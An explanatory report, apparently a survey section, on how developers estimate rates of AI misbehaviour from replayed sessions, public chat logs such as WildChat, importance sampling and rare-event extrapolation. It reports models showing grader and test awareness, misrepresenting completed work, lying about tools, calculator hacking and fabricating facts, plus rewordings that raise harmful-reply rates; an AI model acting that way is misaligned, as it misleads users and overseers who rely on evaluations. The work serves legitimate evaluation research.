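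An average can also hide sessions whose real and simulated versions are easy to tell apart. Suppose the discriminator picks the simulated version as the real one 80% of the time in one half of the sessions and 20% in the other. The average is 50%, but the two versions clearly differ in both halves. In the first half, the simulation might look more realistic because its tools never fail.

A realistic simulator can still give inaccurate rates of misbehaviour. If 1 in 1,000 real commands fails in a way that can lead the model to lie, a simulator might leave out those failures. The omission would be almost impossible to notice in any one session, but it would remove that cause of lying.

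The more direct check is to compare the rates of misalignment in replayed and real sessions. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's Codex sessions with GPT-5.4 and reports that the rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is encouraging, but it is the easiest case for the simulator, because a model repeating its own task is more likely to make calls whose results are on record. The same method forecast higher rates for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories. Comparing those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real sessions would be a harder test.

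### Grader awareness in training and in use

Anthropic has studied a related suspicion, grader awareness, in which a model represents or reasons about a grader that will score its work. Its researchers examined an earlier version of Mythos 5 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. They sampled 50 tokens of the model's output from each coding session, and a grader judged whether the translations showed awareness. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so the researchers checked its results against a second method.

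Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the system card, reports grader awareness in about 24% of training sessions on coding tasks where Anthropic saw a high risk that the model would exploit its grader. The rate was about 3% in real coding sessions, which came from use inside Anthropic. In about 6% of the high-risk training sessions, the model appeared to be working out how to please the grader, and in about 18% it only registered that a grader existed. The model almost never mentioned this in its text, so a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would have missed most of it.

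When the researchers weakened the internal patterns linked to grader awareness, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, pointed out its own good conduct or said it had followed instructions. The changes were mostly in how the model presented its work, and the code stayed largely the same.

They also rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, making the user messages more natural and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The same habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. A test's wording and set-up can therefore make it misrepresent real behaviour, even if they hardly change the model's suspicion. Replaying real conversations also addresses this problem, because the wording is the users' own.

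Tests built from real sessions can still look artificial to the model. Anthropic built some of its audits by continuing or reconstructing real sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. These aroused the least suspicion of the three kinds of audit it compared, and on one internal measure they scored about the same as real sessions. But the autoencoder detected markedly more awareness of being tested in them than in real sessions, and the model, when asked, rated them as more likely to be synthetic. The measures agreed only weakly with one another, so a test that looks realistic on one may not on another.

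In these audits, unlike in OpenAI's replays, an auditing model steers the session towards a situation that might provoke misbehaviour. Stranger scenarios drew more suspicion on every measure. Some scenarios, such as finding a note from another AI about how to escape its restrictions, might seem suspicious even if they really happened. Anthropic has no comparable set of real high-stakes sessions to test this.

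Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers grader awareness that the model puts into words. At the start of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of the longer agentic coding sessions. By the end of training, the rate in environments that teach alignment and harmlessness was about 5%. These figures can't be compared with the 3% for real use of the earlier model because both the model and the measure are different.

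*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a newer result for Mythos 5.2, in which an automatic judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much those choices changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate of misbehaviour up or down.

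## Public chat logs as a substitute for private traffic: WildChat

Replay requires recent conversations, which normally only the developer has. Academics, governments and rival companies that want to test a model on realistic messages need another source, such as WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that volunteers held with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI has checked how well WildChat substitutes for private traffic by replaying conversations from both and comparing the results with real failure rates.

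### Who is in the logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Both were on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers share AI demonstrations, and neither required an account. Before chatting, each visitor had to accept an agreement on how the researchers would collect, use and share the data, and then separately confirm that the researchers could publish it. The researchers logged conversations from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024 and removed personal details such as names and phone numbers. They released 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

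Such a sample leaves out anyone who wouldn't agree to publication, and probably many confidential conversations too. Zhao and colleagues also expect WildChat to overrepresent IT workers, the main audience of Hugging Face, and members of the Reddit communities where people shared the link. They suspect that anonymity attracted users who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about twice the 3.08% it flagged in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Nearly 90% of the flagged messages were sexual. A few persistent users can account for a lot of this material. The most common jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users.

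Harmless uses also skew the logs. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing large chat logs, reports a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations in which people ask the chatbot to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. The table shows the share of conversations on each of five topics. Occasional users were active on 1 to 10 days, and frequent users on 26 or more.

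| Topic | Bing Copilot, occasional users | Bing Copilot, frequent users | WildChat, occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users look more like Bing Copilot's enthusiasts than like its casual users. But Bing Copilot is not a neutral basis for comparison, because around half of its users' requests were simple factual look-ups, as one might expect from a chatbot attached to a search engine.

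WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, so it could partly solve the problem of old data. But its later months contain huge spikes of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, which appear to come from software rather than people. Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main analysis at September 2024 to avoid most of these spikes.

A different mix of requests changes the measured failure rate even if the model behaves identically. Suppose a model gives a disallowed answer to 1% of sexual requests and to no others. If such requests make up 6% of the public log and 2% of private traffic, replaying the log gives 60 failures per 100,000 replies, while the real rate is 20. A second model that fails on 2% of sexual requests would have 120 failures on the log, against a real rate of 40. Both forecasts are three times too high, but the ratio between the two models is correct. A skewed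 log may therefore be more useful for ranking models than for forecasting their failure rates, provided that the models fail on the same kinds of request.

### Filtering the logs into a small, hard test

Several groups have built capability tests by picking out a small set of suitable requests from WildChat. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) created an early example, *WildBench*. They first dropped messages shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no prolific user could dominate. Three models of the time (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers discarded those that all three rated easy or very easy. They then sampled 1,500 tasks, keeping the mix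 of task types close to WildChat's, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

GPT-4-Turbo graded the answers from 1 to 10, using a checklist of 5 to 10 questions written for each task. For the six strongest models in the comparison, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

WildChat withholds 14,743 conversations from its public release for use in WildBench, so that developers who train on WildChat don't also train on the test. But a withheld prompt may still appear in the public data if another user pasted the same prompt into the chatbot.

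*Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work of extracting programming tasks from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It clusters the English, non-toxic conversations by topic, keeps the clusters that match a list of coding keywords, and draws a random sample, half from each source. A language model then reads the first message of each sampled conversation to confirm that it is about programming. For those that pass, the model combines everything the user asked for into one instruction, and a further check removes instructions that are too vague or rely on missing files.

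| Stage | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | about 2 million |
| In coding clusters | 56,680 |
| Random sample | 1,000 |
| Confirmed as programming | 545 |
| Final test items | 387 |

At this yield, a developer who wanted 1,000 items would have to process about 2,600 sampled conversations. The keyword step is crude, since almost half of the sample from the "coding" clusters was not about programming.

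The pipeline also generates a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each item, 2,851 in total. A model's score is the share of requirements it meets on each item, averaged over all items. Dos Santos and colleagues compared the resulting model ranking with the ranking from BigCodeBench, a programming test that took 20 authors a year to build. They report Spearman correlations of up to 1.000, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

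This result is less impressive because the p-values imply that the comparison covered only six models. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.000 to 0.943. Dos Santos and colleagues cite that same difference, on one version of BigCodeBench, to show that Conv-to-Bench does better than the coding questions of Arena-Hard, an automated test built from Chatbot Arena prompts.

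Both pipelines remove the vague and half-finished messages that real users send. Conv-to-Bench also replaces a conversation in which the user added details and corrected mistakes with one complete instruction, which may make the task easier. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found a related problem when language models played the user. In 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, people wrote about 150 words over seven turns. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user on the same tasks, wrote 418 words and made far fewer language errors. The simulated users also disclosed more context and gave more positive feedback, so Liu and colleagues warn that tests based on them may be too optimistic. They did not study rewritten instructions, but tests based on those could be too optimistic as well.

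### Replaying a representative sample

OpenAI's researchers used WildChat to estimate how often a model fails in use. A filtered test can't measure this, so they kept WildChat's mix of requests by drawing about 100,000 conversations at random. They then replayed the conversations with newer models and graded the replies for the same kinds of misbehaviour they track in ChatGPT.

Size alone doesn't identify a WildChat sample. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) also uses 100,000 WildChat conversations, but draws them only from English conversations not tagged as adversarial or explicit. Rates of sexual content or harassment in that sample would be poor estimates of the rates in WildChat as a whole.

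OpenAI published its results in two places, each covering a different set of models. Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added GPT-5 and the older o3, and tracked 19 behaviours. All five models are reasoning models. The errors in the table are mean multiplicative errors relative to the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

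| Result | Williams and colleagues, three models | Sheahan and Carroll, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Error with recent private traffic, all behaviours | 1.75× | not given |
| Error with WildChat, all behaviours | 2.44× | not given |
| Error with WildChat, misalignment only, grader sees reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Error with WildChat, misalignment only, reasoning hidden | 3.1× | 4.0× |
| Correct prediction of which of two models does better | 63.9% | not given |
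| Mean rank correlation between models, within each behaviour | not given | 0.57 |

If a behaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 8 or 49, and one that is off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 11 or 35. WildChat can therefore distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but an outsider could not use it to check whether a developer's published rate should have been 20 or 40 per 100,000. Some individual forecasts had much larger errors than the mean. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of their forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate.

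They also report a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. As with the forecasts from private traffic, this partly reflects the range of the rates, which here spans four orders of magnitude. The rank correlation of 0.57 is more informative because it compares the five models on one behaviour at a time, so it isn't inflated by some behaviours being more common than others.

The 63.9% accuracy is better than guessing, but an auditor who used WildChat to judge which of two GPT-5 models misbehaved less would be wrong in more than a third of comparisons. Private traffic gave the right direction of change in 20 of 27 comparisons (74%) between consecutive releases, across nine kinds of disallowed content and with small changes included. The two percentages cover different behaviours and comparisons, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Any advantage that a skewed log might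 have in ranking models was modest.

Public chat logs can reveal a fault that is new in the model under test. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking, a misuse of the browser tool that first appeared with that model, about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use. The replies in WildChat come from models that predate this behavior, so GPT-5.1 can't have been copying it from them.

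Part of WildChat's larger error may come from how OpenAI sampled it. The private replays select user turns, while the WildChat replays select whole conversations and regenerate the last reply. About 59% of WildChat conversations have only one turn, so about the same share of replays have no earlier exchange in context. Since the average conversation has 2.54 turns, only about 39% (1/2.54) of a uniform sample of turns would be first turns. OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate the effect of sampling from that of the conversations' age or the unusual users.

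### Agents and hidden reasoning

WildChat predicted the behaviours most relevant to agents much less accurately than others. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their eight misalignment behaviours in this group: misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37× larger for these six than for the other behaviours.

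The 37× figure is hard to reconcile with the mean error of 3.6× for all eight misalignment behaviours. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so if 3.6× is an ordinary average, the six agent-related behaviours can average at most (8 × 3.6 − 2)/6, or about 4.5×. That can't be 37 times another average error. The post describes the 37× as a ratio of "raw" errors, so the two figures probably come from different calculations, but it doesn't explain further. A separate statistical score also showed significantly worse forecasts for these behaviours, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

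The explanation is plausible, since WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, this was a mild test for agents, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with many tool calls are much less common than in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody has yet validated a public log against real traffic from a coding agent.

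Outsiders generally can't see a model's reasoning, so it matters how well the grader does without it. Hiding the reasoning increased the mean error from 2.5× to 3.1× in the three-model test and from 3.6× to 4.0× in the five-model test. Williams and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few behaviours a real loss of accuracy could easily go undetected. The average also hides variation between behaviours. For concealed uncertainty, the error grew by a factor of about three, which makes sense because the grader has to know that the model was unsure.

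These tests still had some advantages over an outside audit. OpenAI graded the replies with its own instructions and ran the models with the live product's safeguards. An outside auditor would normally use the API and write new grading instructions, which could add further error.

### Ranking models from four developers

Public logs also allow comparisons that private traffic doesn't, because every developer can run the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. The researchers didn't give the judge a list of forbidden behaviours because companies disagree about what a model may say. A model's score depends on how often the judge found a problem in its replies.

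The researchers compared the ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial multi-turn conversations. Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, though the researchers had to infer some names in the Petri chart from release dates. The Spearman correlation was 0.973, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Moving one model two places in an otherwise identical ranking would produce these figures.

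Such close agreement is surprising, since one method uses ordinary chats and the other is designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. Alternatively, common faults such as inventing facts or complying too readily may largely determine Petri's overall score. In that case, both methods measure general quality, and their agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

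The sample size limits the first explanation. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies will probably not appear among 10,000, so the WildChat ranking must reflect more common faults. It could predict serious misbehaviour only if models with more of these faults also tend to misbehave seriously more often. Release date might also explain the agreement. Both methods show similar trends over time, and if newer models are generally better behaved, two different tests could rank the models in nearly the same order. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a stricter check.

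The judge is also an OpenAI model, so its standard for good behaviour may match the policies on which OpenAI trained its other models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may favour them. When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs were reversed, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against strong favouritism, which should have moved OpenAI's models up the WildChat ranking but not up Anthropic's Petri ranking. This agreement can't rule out a bias that widens or narrows the gaps between models without changing their order, and it doesn't cover the four models missing from the Petri results.

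For the other three companies' models, there are no real failure rates to compare with the WildChat scores. Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models especially well, because all the earlier replies in its conversations came from ChatGPT models. They encourage other developers to run the same validation on their own traffic.

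## Estimating failures too rare for a uniform sample

When a failure is too rare to measure with a uniform sample, a developer can draw more of the sample from traffic where the failure seems likely, then correct the estimate for the uneven selection.

### Oversampling risky traffic and weighting it back

To draw a stratified sample, the developer divides the eligible traffic into groups called strata, such as the turns that a classifier flags as risky and the turns it doesn't. Let W_h be stratum h's share of all traffic, n_h the number of turns drawn from it and k_h the number of failures among them. The estimated prevalence is

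Σ W_h × k_h / n_h

Each stratum's failure rate counts in proportion to its share of traffic, however heavily the developer sampled it.

Importance sampling gives each turn its own selection probability. Suppose turn x makes up a share p(x) of the population and has probability q(x) of selection on each draw. Let f(x) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. After n draws the estimate is

(1/n) Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

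A turn with ten times its ordinary chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. Both estimators are correct on average if every turn that could produce a failure has some chance of selection. A test set made only of past failures doesn't meet this condition, so no weighting of its results can estimate prevalence.

The estimates can still vary a lot from sample to sample. Write μ for the true prevalence and r_h for the failure rate in stratum h. For rare failures, the variances are approximately:

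| Sample | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Uniform | μ/n |
| Stratified | Σ W_h² r_h / n_h |
| Importance | (μ/n) × the average of p(x)/q(x) over all failures in the traffic |

Importance sampling has lower variance than a uniform sample only if the average weight of the failures is below 1. A few badly undersampled failures can push that average above 1. If 90% of failures have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10% have a weight of 20, the average is 2.09, and the variance is about twice that of a uniform sample.

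For rare failures, stratified sampling has a lower variance than uniform sampling when Σ W_h² r_h / n_h is less than μ/n. Here W_h is stratum h's share of the traffic, r_h is its failure rate, n_h is its sample size, μ is the overall failure rate, and n is the total sample size. Nearly all the gain comes from oversampling the strata with higher failure rates, because the two variances are almost the same when each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the traffic.

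YouTube has used these methods to measure how many of its videos break its rules. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, derives the rule that the sampling rate should be proportional to the square root of the expected failure rate. If turns with a high classifier score fail 100 times as often as the rest, the developer should sample them at 10 times the rate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) finds that combining strata with individual weights improves on importance sampling alone, even with noisy scores and poorly chosen strata.

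### What the classifier misses

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of turns. The developer replays 50,000 flagged turns and 50,000 unflagged ones, and the grader finds 100 failures in the flagged part and none in the rest. The estimate is

0.01 × 100/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 0.00002

or 2 per 100,000. The flagged part of this estimate is fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.2 per 100,000. But finding no failures in 50,000 unflagged turns is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 6.0 per 100,000 among such turns. They make up 99% of traffic, so they could add up to about 5.9 per 100,000 to the overall prevalence. The true figure could be nearly 8 per 100,000, and almost all of that uncertainty concerns failures that the classifier didn't flag.

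The usual standard-error formula hides this because it treats zero observed failures as zero uncertainty. It would give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000. Liu warns that importance sampling makes such errors more likely, because it takes fewer items from regions where failures are already sparse. The stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each stratum, worked well for YouTube's data.

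Each failure in the flagged part adds 0.02 per 100,000 to the estimate, while each failure in the unflagged part adds 1.98, or 99 times as much. A single failure in the unflagged part would double the estimate, even if the grader had marked it as a failure by mistake.

The design's gain over a uniform sample of 100,000 turns depends on the share of failures the classifier misses. If that share is m, the variance is (0.02 + 1.96m) times that of the uniform sample.

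| Share of failures missed | Variance relative to a uniform sample |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| One third | 0.67 |
| Half | 1.00 |
| Two thirds | 1.33 |

With a perfect classifier, the sample is as informative as a uniform sample 50 times its size. If the classifier misses a tenth of failures, the advantage falls below fivefold, and if it misses half, the advantage disappears.

The sample itself provides little information about m. If unflagged turns fail at a rate of 1 per 100,000, the classifier is missing a third of all failures, yet there is a 61% chance that a sample of 50,000 unflagged turns will contain no failures. Sampling more unflagged turns and fewer flagged ones helps. Changing the split from 50,000 of each to 10,000 flagged and 90,000 unflagged raises the standard error of the flagged part from 0.2 to 0.45 per 100,000, but lowers the upper bound on the unflagged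 part's contribution from 5.9 to 3.3.

Importance sampling can produce worse errors, because a continuous score may leave some turns with almost no chance of selection. Liu notes that when a developer sets selection rates from past results, a score range with no past failures may get an estimated failure rate of zero and never be sampled again. People who upload forbidden videos can also learn to make ones that score low. Liu recommends drawing a fixed fraction λ of the sample from ordinary traffic, typically between 0.1 and 0.5, which guarantees that no weight exceeds 1/λ.

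The classifier's task is harder in a replay than at YouTube, because the developer chooses the conversations before the candidate model has replied. The classifier sees only the prefix and perhaps the old model's reply, which may contain no sign of a fault that is new in the candidate. If grading costs much more than generating replies, the developer can first generate a reply to every prefix and use the classifier only to choose which replies to grade.

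### Searching for inputs that cause a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling to measure. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and artificial inputs such as random strings of Python code tokens. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they established with about 4.3 billion runs, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use 65,536 runs.

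Two of the four estimators use importance sampling over inputs:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling raises the probability of input tokens that, taken one at a time, push the model towards the target output.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes an input one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs closer to producing the target. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

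The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity or output scores, without having to find an input that produces the target:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the internal activity for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.
- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the gap would close.

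Importance sampling was the most accurate approach. Its gradient method did better on smaller models and its random walk did better on larger ones. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and the bell curve method was barely more accurate than a constant guess.

Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which can be as hard as finding a successful attack. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoids this search but assumes that the two parts into which it splits the model's internal activity are independent. All the experiments used inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, unlike the tokens in real conversations.

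Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the importance-sampling estimators often return exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million could become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before.

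Their method was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, despite the extra false alarms.

### Estimating how often one request gets a harmful reply

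Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input. A chatbot normally chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured this on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test, without any jailbreaks. They took one reply to each request with the model always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 random replies per request. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one reply the grader labeled harmful.

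| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grader errors could account for some of the right-hand column. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader's error rate was usually lower than that, but the errors may differ between models. The estimated probability of harm for each request is more useful than whether a harmful reply ever appeared.

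Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues draw replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight them. They create this version with a technique called activation steering. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusal and partly remove it, which makes harmful replies more common.

If the altered model differs too much from the original, it will produce replies the original would almost never give, and the estimates will become erratic. To prevent this, the researchers blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They test different settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the one they expect to give the least variable estimates.

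Each harmful reply then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This is the importance-sampling formula from above, applied to the possible replies to a single request. A reply with a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the original model and 10⁻⁶ under the unsafe one gets a weight of 1/1,000.

With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies overall, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also needed fewer replies in tests of flattery and invented facts, each of which used 20 leading questions and two models.

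The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary replies contained no harm, so it provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities. One of the published estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check. The method also assumes that the unsafe model produces the kinds of harmful reply that the original would, and it needs access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that samples from the original model and needs no unsafe version. As it generates replies, it devotes more of the budget to the most informative partial replies.

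Small changes in wording had large effects on the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling on a subset of 100 requests confirmed the pattern. In 100 tries per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of their worst rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model responds when other users word the same request differently.

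To forecast the risk from unseen requests, the researchers split all 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% for the forecast and 70% as the test. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because each request had 25 rewordings, and almost every request had rewordings in both groups. The experiment therefore shows only that the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests, not new kinds of request. The method also can't forecast a probability higher than any in the first group, because F(τ) is already 1 there.

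### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast risks higher than any observed so far. For each query in a small sample, they measure the probability P that the model's reply shows the behaviour, then convert P to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises with P.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large values, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then at the top of the distribution

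ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a P above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a P above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a P of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to individual queries. If the one-in-1,000 figure were three times as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about four times as high.

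In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest P among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

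To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, and were right 75% of the time about whether the highest P would exceed one half. Angell and colleagues' estimator could supply such probabilities with less computation.

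The highest P doesn't measure prevalence, since one very risky query may be a tiny part of traffic. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all n queries, which depends on every query's probability of failure. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is especially risky.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the sample and that the sample includes the riskiest kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

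A rare but dangerous kind of request can cause such errors. If it makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none, while 100,000 queries will contain about ten. When the sample contains none, the ten highest scores all come from other kinds of request, and the line through them does not account for the dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model so that its highest risks fall closer to the line, which improved forecasts on new sets of the same kinds of prompt.

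### Tools and uses absent from old traffic

If a candidate model comes with a new tool for sending email, the old logs contain no conversations that use it. The developer can't oversample those conversations or correct for their absence by reweighting. Extrapolation has the same limitation. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses for more capable models.

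Failures that involve tools also depend on what the tools return. Williams and colleagues' forecast for calculator hacking was far too low, mainly because the replay environment differed from the live product. Oversampling conversations that involve arithmetic would have produced more cases, but it would only have made the estimate of the rate in that environment more precise. Extrapolating from the riskiest conversations would not have corrected the error either, because the replay would have distorted the probabilities used to fit the line. Angell and colleagues avoided the problem by testing single requests to models without tools. They suggest extending their method to longer conversations by simulating the user, but the estimates would then also depend on how realistic the simulation is.

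Importance sampling can be dangerous with agents because it makes failures more common. An unsafe version of a coding agent could do real damage if it had access to live systems. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly for this reason. Simulated tools would prevent that damage but could make the estimate less accurate.

A limited release of the candidate would provide conversations that include its new tools and uses. Jones and colleagues suggest this as one way to get a representative sample, though they note it can't account for changes in use over time.

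## Test sets made from past failures and attacks

Developers keep test sets made only of past failures because a few hundred inputs that have caused trouble before take little compute to run on every new model. These sets can't measure how common failures are. OpenAI calls its collection Challenging Prompts and has checked how well it predicts changes in real use.

Williams and colleagues describe Challenging Prompts as production prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. OpenAI's system cards report the share of replies to these prompts that are unsafe, for several kinds of disallowed content. The prompts come from real users, so artificial wording can't explain any weakness in the forecasts.

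### Finding failures in traffic

To build such a set, a developer has to find the failures among millions of conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one method OpenAI has used. Reasoning models act as judges and, without being given a list of faults, look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, quote the evidence and group similar cases.

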